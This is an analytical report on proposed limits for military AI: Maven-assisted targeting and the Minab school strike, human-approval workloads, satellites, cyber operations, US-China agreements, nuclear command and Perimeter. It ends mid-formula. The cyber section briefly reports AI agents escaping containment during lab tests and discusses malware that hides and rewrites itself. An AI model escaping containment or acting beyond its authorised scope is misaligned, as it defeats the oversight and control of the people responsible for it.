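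Lamberth and Scharre describe a simpler option for countries worried about swarms that hunt people: prohibit all small armed drones, including those steered by a person. This would avoid arguments about software. But it is a limit on possession, and it would severely weaken armies that depend on such drones, such as Ukraine's. It would certainly slow building if states accepted it, but a state at war is unlikely to.

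Russia and the United States, which both insisted on weakening the UN experts' text, would probably refuse even the narrower ban. Ukraine might also refuse while it is short of soldiers.

### How Maven chose targets in Iran

Arquilla's limit on bombing is mostly about software that helps people choose targets. American forces used such software in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Their main system, the Maven Smart System, is a decision-support system made by Palantir, and it grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how it works:

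1. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield.
2. It lists targets of the kind a commander wants, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and ranks them by importance.
3. It finds the unit best placed to attack each one and suggests a route and munitions.
4. An officer reviews the target and orders the strike.
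5. Maven examines reports of the damage and produces a new list within minutes.

By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. These included over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base. Only some of these strikes were strategic bombing in Arquilla's sense, but the same software and staff handled all of them.

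Israel has used a similar system in Gaza, called Habsora or "the Gospel", which recommends bombing targets. Arquilla links it to tens of thousands of deaths and believes officers tend to defer to its recommendations. The death toll alone is not enough to measure the software's contribution, because the toll also depends on how much harm to civilians Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

### What went wrong at Minab

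On the first day of the war with Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school, next to a Revolutionary Guard base in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the attack. The US government has not accepted responsibility, though Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike.

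Early reports blamed people rather than AI. Albergotti (2026) interviewed former military officials for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. They thought the site had probably been on an American target list before the war. Staff would normally have reviewed it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Iranian business listings included the school. Analysts either missed this information or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since software could have compared old images with new ones or searched the internet.

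Later reporting described a larger role for Maven. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. These people said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven recommended it as a target for the first day, and that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Three sources told CNN that the targeting platform had repeatedly issued warnings to re-check old intelligence and that staff had ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

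These accounts are mostly compatible. People made the false record or failed to correct it, Maven turned the record into a recommendation, and other people approved it. If the warnings appeared as CNN's sources describe, part of the software worked. It is unclear whether staff working without Maven would have caught the error. They would have used the same false record, but they might have spent hours on a list that Maven produced in minutes.

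No official inquiry has published findings on Maven's part in the strike. The UN mission concluded that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*), but American officials did not respond to its requests for information. The Pentagon's report was still unpublished in late October, and Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections. Most public information about Maven's role therefore comes from unnamed people, some of whom may want to protect the software or the staff who used it.

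Arquilla's limit probably would not have prevented the strike. By most accounts, a person had approved the strike. The planners also seem to have thought they were attacking a military base, so a rule about civilian infrastructure would not have stopped them. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued after the strike that armed forces should not choose targets "based solely on automated or AI-generated recommendations". That rule would have helped only if it also covered an officer who accepts a recommendation without checking it.

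### Is human approval a limit at 500 targets a day?

Arquilla puts the average in the opening weeks at about 500 targets a day. At that rate, one officer approving every strike around the clock would have about 2.9 minutes for each. The US Air Force's "Dragon" initiative aims for 1,000 targets an hour, which would leave 3.6 seconds for each.

These figures are the average time between strikes, and reviewers working in parallel can spend longer than that on each target. If each target needs 30 minutes of a trained reviewer's attention, the Iran war's pace of 500 targets a day requires 250 hours of work, which 32 people can do in eight-hour shifts. Meaningful approval is therefore possible at that pace if there are enough reviewers. The Air Force's target rate of 1,000 an hour, kept up for a whole day, would require 12,000 hours of work and 1,500 reviewers.

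There may have been too few reviewers even at the slower pace. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing The Washington Post, reports that planners added hundreds of locations to the lists of possible targets in the weeks before the Minab attack, which left too much material to handle.

A reviewer may also trust the machine too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House warned that this bias could turn approval into "a mere formality". Haste makes it worse. Suppose one in every 100 recommended targets is really a civilian site, so a daily list of 500 contains five. Careful reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the errors would approve one civilian site a day, while hurried reviewers who catch 40 per cent would approve three.

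More accurate software doesn't necessarily reduce the number of mistakes, because it may encourage commanders to attack more targets. If an army cuts its error rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent but goes from 100 targets a day to 500, the number of civilian sites it mistakenly targets each day rises from 1 to 2.5.

Even a correctly identified target may be a bad one to hit. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it is wise. Killing an enemy commander may be legal and still turn local people against the army responsible. A reviewer might confirm in a few seconds that a vehicle is a tank, but nobody can weigh the political effects of a strike that quickly. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that Western armed forces can't keep their present form of oversight while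 choosing targets at machine speed. He wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements should stay with people.

At 3.6 seconds per target, human approval does little more than establish who is responsible. That has some value, since an officer who expects to answer for a mistake may refuse to approve a strike, but an officer who refuses often will slow everyone else down.

### A rule on checks

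A minimum time per target would be easy to write, but it might not have saved the school in Minab. If reviewers followed normal practice, they had a day or two before the strike. An officer can look at a false record for half an hour and still believe it. A rule on what reviewers must check would be more useful, and it could require that:

- staff compare recent images of the site with older ones
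- a second reviewer uses sources other than the database behind the recommendation
- nobody can dismiss a warning about old intelligence without giving a written reason
- a specialist in civilian harm examines any site close to homes, schools or hospitals.

The second requirement matters because an error in one database can mislead everyone who uses it. If two reviewers work independently and each catches 80 per cent of errors, only 4 per cent get past both. If both rely on the same false record, the second may catch nothing that the first missed.

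The American military has adopted some similar measures. *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (The Yeshiva World, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether civilians use a building. Central Command has also strengthened its procedures for reviewing planned targets. But Maven still can't correct the official databases, and the United States can relax its own procedures whenever it wants to move faster.

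An agreed list of checks might also make existing law easier to apply. Armed forces must already take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains that failing to do so is not itself a war crime, although gross failures can be evidence of one. A court would find it easier to decide whether an officer skipped a required check than whether a precaution was feasible.

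Requiring staff to check targets before a strike would hinder an army more against moving targets than fixed ones. Staff can check factories, bridges and bases before a war and again shortly before a strike. A missile launcher that stops for 20 minutes would escape during a 30-minute check. A workable rule would probably require full checks for fixed targets and quicker ones for moving weapons. Armies under direct attack would need to respond faster still.

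Scharre told Rodriguez that a speed limit on warfare seems appealing but that he doesn't know how to impose one in practice. A rule on checks would set a speed limit for one kind of attack, in which delay seldom puts the attacker's own forces in immediate danger. Chinese and American writers may also have some common ground on the larger problem. CNAS (2021) notes that Chinese scholars write about a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans about "hyperwar", both meaning combat too fast for people to control.

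Arquilla would expect slower bombing to sacrifice even less, because he thinks strategic bombing seldom wins wars. The United States dropped more bombs on North Vietnam than fell on Nazi Germany, and still lost. His strongest counterexample is Serbia, which withdrew from Kosovo in 1999 partly because of 78 days of bombing. But even if bombing rarely wins a war alone, speed can matter within a campaign. In Klare's account, American officials say, in effect, that they value speed because Maven let them disable Iran's forces faster than Iran could restore them.

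The Pentagon is under orders to adopt AI faster, so it would probably refuse any rule that capped its pace. Israel, which has relied on similar software, might refuse too. States that agreed would still have to define a strategic target, since one power station can supply both a hospital and an arms factory. They would also have to define an AI-generated target, because software now handles so much intelligence that it may have played some part in almost every target, including those a person first proposed.

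### Satellites and early warning

Human approval works better when there are few decisions to make. A country planning to attack 40 satellites could spend ten hours of staff time on each and need only 400 hours, most of them before a war. Keeping a person in charge would be a small disadvantage in attacks with missiles, and a somewhat larger one in jamming or hacking that had to follow a satellite's changing signals.

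Attacking satellites is also more dangerous than most bombing, because some of them watch for missile launches. A government that suddenly lost these satellites might think a nuclear attack was about to follow, and it would have less information to check whether that was true. Software that attacked such a satellite because the satellite had helped an enemy ship aim could start a nuclear crisis that no one intended.

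Arquilla includes satellites only tentatively, and his rule would still let a person order an attack on them. A stronger rule would forbid attacks on early-warning satellites and their ground stations. This would be clearer, but it would require countries to give up more. The satellites that detect nuclear missiles can often detect conventional ones too, so a country about to launch hundreds of conventional missiles would have a strong reason to disable those satellites first.

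Other activities in orbit are hard to classify as peaceful or hostile. A satellite that can approach another to repair it can also damage it. Ten minutes of jamming leaves no wreckage but may be enough to hide an attack.

There is a partial precedent in the Cold War, when, as Lamberth and Scharre point out, the United States and the Soviet Union both held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons without a formal agreement. But only two countries had to cooperate then, and each could see a benefit in leaving the other's satellites alone. The Chinese army has since advertised for AI tools to counter American satellites, so China may want to keep this option. The United States might also hesitate to give it up if Chinese satellites were guiding missiles towards its ships.

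### Offensive cyber operations

Arquilla would let machines defend computer networks on their own, but he doesn't propose a matching limit on attacks. Scharre thinks militaries will adopt AI fastest and most dangerously in cyberwarfare, because software can act at machine speed without having to move fuel or troops. CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) predicts that armed forces will start using AI agents in offensive cyber operations over the next few years.

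Malware has long been able to spread by itself, but people wrote each new version of Conficker, a worm that infected computers across the internet, as defenders fought it. Scharre worries about malware that could study a network, hide from its defenders and rewrite itself. CNAS notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed in summer 2026 that AI agents had escaped containment during tests of the agents' cyber skills.

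States could require a person to approve each network that an agent attacks, and could forbid programs that spread without a limit. If each infected computer infects two more every hour, one infected computer becomes nine after two hours and 59,049 after ten. Requiring approval at the edge of the target network would stop the program before it spread to a hospital or another country.

An approval rule would mean losing a lot of military capability. Some of the most valuable targets are networks with no internet connection. A program inside one cannot contact its operator for approval, just as a jammed drone cannot, so the rule might put those networks out of reach. It would also slow an attacker who had to find a way through before the defenders noticed.

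The line between attack and espionage is even harder to draw. A state may break into an electricity company to learn how its network works, and the same access would let it turn off the power. Intelligence agencies deny carrying out such operations, so they are unlikely to ask for permission under a treaty. Even Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations.

So all three major powers would probably refuse a general limit. They would give up much less by accepting a rule that protects particular targets, such as hospitals or the networks that control nuclear weapons.

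### Can a rule leave defence alone?

One advantage of Arquilla's exemption for defence is that navies could keep automatic guns such as the Phalanx. Summers likewise treats automated air defence as a narrow case, because people set its limits in advance. The Pentagon's directive already makes a similar exemption from its senior review.

But automatic defence can kill the wrong people. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries twice hit their own side. CNAS (2022) warned that weapons on high alert could misidentify a routine incident as an attack and respond automatically.

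Defensive weapons are also hard to define. Suppose 200 drones protect a fleet by ramming anything that attacks it. If they can fly only 10 kilometres and carry no explosives, they pose little threat to a rival fleet 100 kilometres away. But enemy aircraft may launch missiles from 100 kilometres, so the admiral will want drones that can reach the aircraft before they fire. The admiral may also want the drones to carry explosives, since ramming might not bring down a large aircraft. With these changes, the drones can attack enemy ships, even though the admiral wanted each change for protection. Britain's navy posed the same problem for Germany before 1914, because ships that protected Britain could also threaten Germany.

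Even a short-range weapon becomes threatening if its owner moves it close to an enemy. A rule that lets a ship fire automatically at anything within 10 kilometres is defensive in mid-ocean, but if the ship sails to within 8 kilometres of an enemy harbour, the same rule lets it fire on boats leaving port.

A rule could address some of this by describing what the weapon does. It might exempt weapons only while they fire at incoming missiles and drones, or limit their range and explosive power. Lamberth and Scharre suggest another approach, in which countries agree on how autonomous ships should behave near other ships and how armed ones should signal before using force. Such an agreement would govern the swarm's conduct without anyone having to decide whether it was a defensive weapon.

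Even purely defensive weapons can help an attacker by blocking retaliation. If a country could stop 30 missiles and its rival fired 200, 170 would get through. But if the country first destroyed 180 of them in a surprise attack, it could stop the remaining 20. Lamberth and Scharre list anti-ballistic missile systems among the weapons that states may want to limit, both for this reason and because they can provoke a costly arms race. Drone defences would have the same effect if they were good enough to protect an attacker from retaliation.

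Cyber defence is also hard to separate from attack. A program that searches its owner's software for weaknesses will also find weaknesses in a rival's copy. The exemption might cover repairing the owner's network but not entering anyone else's, even to stop an attack. Some defenders would find that too strict, because it would leave the attacker's computers running.

Few governments would refuse an exemption for defence. They would be more likely to interpret it too broadly, since almost any weapon can protect something. The table shows what a military would give up under each option if its rivals accepted the same rule.

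| Rule | Military cost | Danger avoided | Hardest case | Likely to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomous weapons that target people | Moderate, but high under heavy jamming | Attacks on civilians and surrendering soldiers | A drone that searches for rifles | Russia, the United States |
| Fixed checks on AI-recommended bombing targets | Low for buildings, high for moving launchers | Errors repeated at high speed | A power station serving a hospital and an arms factory | The United States, Israel |
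| No attacks on early-warning satellites | Moderate | Mistaken fear of a nuclear attack | A satellite that detects both nuclear and conventional missiles | China, perhaps the United States |
| Human approval for each network attacked | High | Malware spreading beyond its target | Espionage that could become sabotage | All three major powers |
| Exemption for defence | None | Defeat by attacks too fast for people to stop | A long-range swarm guarding a fleet | Few |

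## What have Washington and Beijing agreed, and does it limit anything?

Arquilla would leave people in charge of any attack with weapons of mass destruction. The United States and China have already agreed to that in writing for nuclear weapons. They have since promised each other talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. According to the American account, they also agreed in November that people should be involved in every major military operation, but they committed to less in the published texts.

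### From Geneva to Washington

Officials from the two countries first held formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The participating departments listed in Watson's (2024) *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* include no defence ministry from either side. Yet the meeting focused on military uses of AI, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Brookings describes the delegations as mismatched because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials.

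Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The White House added that the leaders wanted to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", which doesn't rule out anything specific.

The Geneva talks did not continue under the new American administration. In mid-2026 Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still described the Lima statement as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that the countries had gone more than two years without official talks when Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume them.

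Xi visited Washington in September. The official Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The next exchange in the dialogue is in November. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

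The White House announced the same dialogue and channel but called the technology "super intelligence", or SI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said China had agreed to use that name too, though the Chinese list says "AI" throughout. Berkowitz also found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would tell the other.

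### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that people should have a role in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

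Beijing's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. In it, Xi urges both countries to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view, not as an agreement, and doesn't mention military decisions. No written statement from either government includes the agreement that Bessent described.

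| Date | Wording | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Both governments' written accounts |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents | Both governments' written accounts |
| November 2026 | "AI always remains under human control" | China's written account, as Xi's view |
| November 2026 | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Bessent's television interview |

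Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for a three-way summit. Their *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but doesn't mention AI. Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Reuters also reports that Trump summarized the AI talks by saying only that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good. Trump rejected global regulation of AI the same day, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

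Bessent also described the agreement in two different ways. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a drone choosing one soldier to attack. He later mentioned only decisions to launch "major" operations. A general who ordered an invasion and then let ten thousand drones find their own targets would satisfy the later version but not the earlier one. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

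Unwritten understandings can hold. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow seem to have held back somewhat on anti-satellite weapons without a formal agreement. But each could see what the other launched, whereas nobody outside the Shenzhen talks knows what Xi thinks he accepted. Trump and Xi could settle the wording at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they are due to meet again.

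### From a satellite to a launch order

The Lima statement is the clearest of these texts, but it covers only one part of nuclear command and control. That term means the sensors, communications and procedures through which governments order the use of nuclear weapons or hold them back. In simplified form, a response to an apparent missile attack goes through six stages:

| Stage | What happens | What AI might do |
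|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites see the heat of rocket engines, and radars later track the missiles | Pick out faint signals and discard false ones |
| Assessment | Officers compare the sensors and report how sure they are | Combine the data into one probability |
| Options | Staff show the leader prepared plans and give advice | Choose which plans to show and predict the enemy's reply |
| Decision | The leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons | Nothing, under the Lima statement |
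| Order | Staff confirm the leader's identity and send a coded order | Find a route for the message if links are damaged |
| Launch | Crews check the code and fire | Adjust the missile's path |

The Lima statement plainly applies to the decision to use nuclear weapons. It arguably also applies to the order and the launch, since a machine that could send a valid order by itself would have taken the decision away from the leader. It does not mention the steps that inform the decision, such as detection, assessment and the preparation of options. American policy had gone further in 2022, when the Biden administration promised to keep a person involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear weapons.

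A leader may make the decision in person and still depend heavily on software. Suppose that on a tense day the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000. The warning software detects 99 per cent of attacks but also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of days without an attack. If it reports an attack, the chance that the report is correct is only about 9 per cent, because false alarms are roughly ten times as common as real detections. A president who has heard that the software is 99 per cent accurate could easily assume that the attack is almost certainly real.

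If a second, independent sensor of the same quality also reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real rises to about 91 per cent, but it stays at 9 per cent if the second screen only repeats the first program's conclusion.

Independent sensors have prevented a mistake before. On 9 November 1979, a training scenario got into the live American warning computers, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing. Software that merged every sensor's readings into one assessment might be right more often than people are, but it would weaken this check unless officers could still see the separate readings.

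Advice on options could matter as much as the warning. In Payne's simulated crises, one language model used nuclear weapons far more often when it faced a deadline, and a real nuclear alert has a deadline too. AI could also make such decisions safer by catching errors and giving leaders more time to think. The pledge doesn't cover these stages, so it doesn't distinguish good uses from bad ones. Both countries may also be adding AI there. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) cites Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who sees signs that both are integrating it more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

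### Russia and Perimeter

The United States, Britain and France publicly promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions on nuclear weapons, and China joined the Americans in a similar promise at Lima. Russia has made no such pledge. It also inherited Perimeter, the system that has come closest to automatic retaliation. Soviet engineers built Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", so that the country could strike back even if an American attack killed its leaders, and it entered service in 1985. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, described it roughly as follows:

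1. The high command switches the system on in a crisis.
2. Sensors look for the light, ground shocks, radiation and pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If they do, it waits.
4. If the links are dead, the authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If those officers decide to act, they fire command rockets, which fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

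On this account, a human officer still makes the final decision, but would be cut off from the government and have only the system's readings to rely on. Yarynich said that Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but Russia has not revealed how much of it has changed since the 1980s.

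Even if Russia had joined the Lima statement, it could probably have kept Perimeter in this form. It is less clear whether the statement would allow a version without the officers. Moscow could argue that a leader who switched it on had already decided to launch if certain conditions were met, and that the machine only had to check them. The Pentagon's directive accepts similar reasoning when an officer releases an ordinary autonomous weapon. In a nuclear crisis, however, the situation might change completely between the leader's decision and the launch.

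Yarynich thought Perimeter made the world safer because leaders who were sure their forces would retaliate had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning and could wait to see whether any warheads landed. The argument is reasonable up to a point, and it means that keeping machines out of nuclear retaliation isn't always the more stable choice. But the system would have had to distinguish a nuclear attack from any other disaster that might trigger its sensors and cut its communication links. The Soviet Union also kept it secret, so it could not deter the United States.

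### A promise that costs nothing

A common objection to the Lima statement is that no government would let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons anyway. If so, Biden and Xi gave up something neither wanted, so the pledge changed nothing. The statement didn't cancel any missile or warning program.

The objection is mostly right, but the history of Perimeter shows an exception. A government has some reason to automate its retaliation if it fears that a first strike will kill its leaders or cut them off from their forces. That fear could grow as missiles become faster and harder to detect, so the pledge may become both more valuable and harder to keep than it was in 2024. States banned blinding lasers before any army depended on them, and it may likewise be easier to rule out automatic launch before any country's deterrent relies on it.

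Supporters of agreements that demand little of either side also say that they give rivals practice for harder ones. The Cold War offers some support for this. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1972 they signed their first limits on strategic missiles. The hotline limited no weapons, but two hostile governments had agreed on it and run it together. Still, it may not have led to the missile limits, because the same wish to avoid nuclear war could have produced both.

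The record since Lima is less encouraging. The two governments might have kept talking if agreeing on nuclear weapons had given them useful practice, but their official talks on AI had lapsed. Xi did apply "human control" to AI in general in September and again in Shenzhen, and Bessent says the leaders extended the idea to major military operations. But wider use of the phrase doesn't show that the two governments agree on what it means. Beijing might think a commander controls a swarm if he can call it off, while Washington might think he controls it because he chose the area it searches.

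### What American and Chinese experts proposed

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai tried to make the phrase more exact in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both had taken part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since October 2019, as Sisson explains in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

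Sisson proposed that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program might malfunction, go beyond its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The targeted country might then have only minutes to work out whether its rival had ordered the attack.

Jiang suggested four measures, as AsiaOne reports them:

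- AI should never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems.
- The two countries should protect critical infrastructure, such as energy, finance and healthcare.
- They should agree on what "meaningful human control" is, so that they can't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy.
- They should set up a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents.

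The rule on cyberattacks would limit more than the Lima statement does, because armed forces might actually want AI agents to attack networks on their own. They would still give up much less under this rule than under one requiring approval for every network.

The rule's weak point is that the same cables and satellites may carry both nuclear and conventional orders. An agent assigned to disrupt communications at an air base that also houses nuclear bombers might break into a nuclear network without recognizing it as one. Each side could prevent this by telling the other which networks to avoid, but a suspicious government would see that as handing over a list of targets.

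Sharing such a list has a precedent. Every January since 1992, even during several crises, India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of nuclear facilities that they have promised not to attack. A list of military networks would reveal much more than these do, because they cover reactors and similar sites, which are usually visible to satellites already.

A hotline would avoid that problem. If an American program got loose in a Chinese network, Washington could say that the intrusion was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation before Beijing treated it as a deliberate attack. But Beijing would have to answer the call, and Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom AsiaOne cites, doubts the value of the existing military hotline. Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Freeman says officials in Beijing won't talk to Washington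 until the top leadership has decided on a response, which can take days.

Two programs that responded to each other every two seconds would finish their exchange long before that. A hotline could still matter afterwards, when people on each side were deciding whether to retaliate on a larger scale. After an accident, Beijing might do better to let duty officers pass on basic facts without waiting for political approval.

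Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. China has an obvious office to negotiate them, because one department of its foreign ministry handles AI, nuclear weapons and missiles. In Washington, the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon share responsibility for AI.

### An encounter between two uncrewed ships

A more practical proposal is to copy an agreement that navies have used for over fifty years. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely, aimed guns at each other and sometimes collided. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which CNAS lists among the measures that helped them avoid miscalculation. It required ships to stay well clear of each other, banned simulated attacks on passing vessels, and required captains to signal their intentions in an agreed code. The navies also met every year to review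 what had gone wrong. Dangerous incidents became less common.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested a counterpart for autonomous vehicles in the same CNAS analysis. CNAS (2024) later proposed confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems, mainly to prevent incidents that might inflame tensions between the United States and China. It noted that two countries can adopt such measures more easily than a large group.

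The rules would have to handle encounters like this hypothetical one. An American uncrewed ship is following a Chinese one to photograph its antennas and is programmed to approach to 500 metres. To avoid capture, the Chinese ship is programmed to turn and block the path of any vessel that comes within 1,000 metres, and to open fire on any that comes within 500 metres.

The American ship starts 4,000 metres behind and travels at 15 metres a second, while the Chinese ship travels at 10. The gap closes by 5 metres a second, so it reaches 1,000 metres after ten minutes. The Chinese ship then turns round and heads for the American one. Assuming the turn takes no time, the gap now closes by 25 metres a second and falls to 500 metres in 20 seconds. The Chinese ship then fires, even though both programmers had written cautious rules and neither wanted a fight. Most of the final closing speed came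 from the Chinese ship's own turn, yet its records would show an American vessel bearing down on it.

An incidents agreement might include these rules:

- An uncrewed military ship broadcasts that it has no crew and whether an operator is in control.
- It stays at least 2,000 metres from the other side's ships.
- If two ships come closer than that anyway, each turns away, and neither turns towards the other.
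- Neither aims a weapon or a targeting radar at the other.
- Each side keeps an officer on call who can take control of its ship.

Under these rules, the American ship would come within 2,000 metres after 400 seconds, slow to 10 metres a second and hold its distance. The Chinese ship would have no reason to turn. If it turned by mistake, the American ship would turn away and, being faster, could get away. The Americans would get worse photographs, but that is a minor loss. Neither side would have to reveal any software, because the rules concern only how ships behave, which each side could check on radar.

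Under the Cold War agreement, captains on both sides wanted to avoid collisions partly because their own sailors could die. This agreement would lack that advantage. In March 2023, two Russian jets intercepted an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and broke its propeller, which forced it to crash. Jonathan Panter thinks the Russians probably understood that the United States was unlikely to retaliate for a drone. He contrasts this with late 2022, when Russian aircraft nearly shot down a crewed British surveillance plane, which senior defence officials thought could have had severe consequences. An agreement about accidents does little to stop a state from damaging machines on purpose.

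Agreeing on how each side should treat the other's drones would still help. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea while its mother ship was nearby, and returned it five days later. A rule on who may handle a drone, and when, would have made that dispute less likely. The memorandum that the two armed forces promised in September could include one, since it is about preventing crises.

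### What confidence-building can do for a race

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (November 2026), Lonergan judged the September agreements to be confidence-building measures, not arms control. The dialogue and the incident channel would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and nobody would verify or enforce the agreements. Lonergan thinks the agreements are meant to make each side less opaque to the other and to reduce the danger of accidental or inadvertent escalation.

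An incidents agreement would fit the same description even if it bound both sides, because it would govern how ships behave, not how many there are. The Lima statement is closer to a use restriction because it rules out one use of a machine, but it too has no means of verification.

Confidence-building measures could slow the arms buildup only indirectly, by making each government less alarmed by the other. In Richardson's equations this would lower k, the strength of each side's reaction to the other, and even a slight fall could matter if the competition is close to running out of control. But no evidence shows that a hotline affects what armies buy in this way. If Washington explains that a drone strayed because of a software fault, Chinese planners still don't know how many more drones to expect.

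The 1972 agreement is not encouraging on this point. It made encounters at sea safer, but neither navy had been buying ships out of fear of collisions. The Soviet navy kept growing, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration set out to build a 600-ship fleet.

The new dialogue might do more if the two sides used it to explain how they approve and test weapons. American planners now have to guess whether anyone in Beijing can stop an unreliable weapon from entering service. An outline of China's procedure would give away few military secrets. Sharing it would help most if the competition resembles a stag hunt, in which both armies would rather not field untested systems.

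So far both governments have kept competing while they talk. Bessent said in the same interview that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Beijing says that AI safety should not become an excuse for such barriers. If an incidents agreement made each voyage less likely to start a crisis, both navies might decide it was safe enough to send out more uncrewed ships.

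## How could rivals check that a limit is kept?

Verification, or checking that another party is keeping an agreement, is much easier for some limits on military AI than for others. A navy can see on its own radar that a rival's uncrewed ship has come too close, but nobody on the ground can see whether a drone overhead is waiting for a person's approval or choosing a target by itself.

Kallenborn points out in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025) that autonomy may be just a setting on a drone that a person normally controls. Even the drone's owner may not know what it can do. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, warns that countries buying AI-enabled weapons often can't independently check the software that shapes targeting.

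Software updates make the problem worse. If inspectors examine 1,000 drones on Monday and find that none can attack without an operator, the army can still load a different program onto all of them on Tuesday. By contrast, a country that has scrapped 1,000 missiles would need months or years to replace them, and its rivals would probably notice.

### Why armies keep inspectors out

More frequent inspections would help, but armies have good reasons to refuse them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspection has to be open enough to expose cheating without giving the inspecting side a large military advantage, but often no level of openness does both.

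Their model can be simplified by giving present and future payoffs equal weight. A state then keeps a promise not to arm if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × r ≥ λG − k

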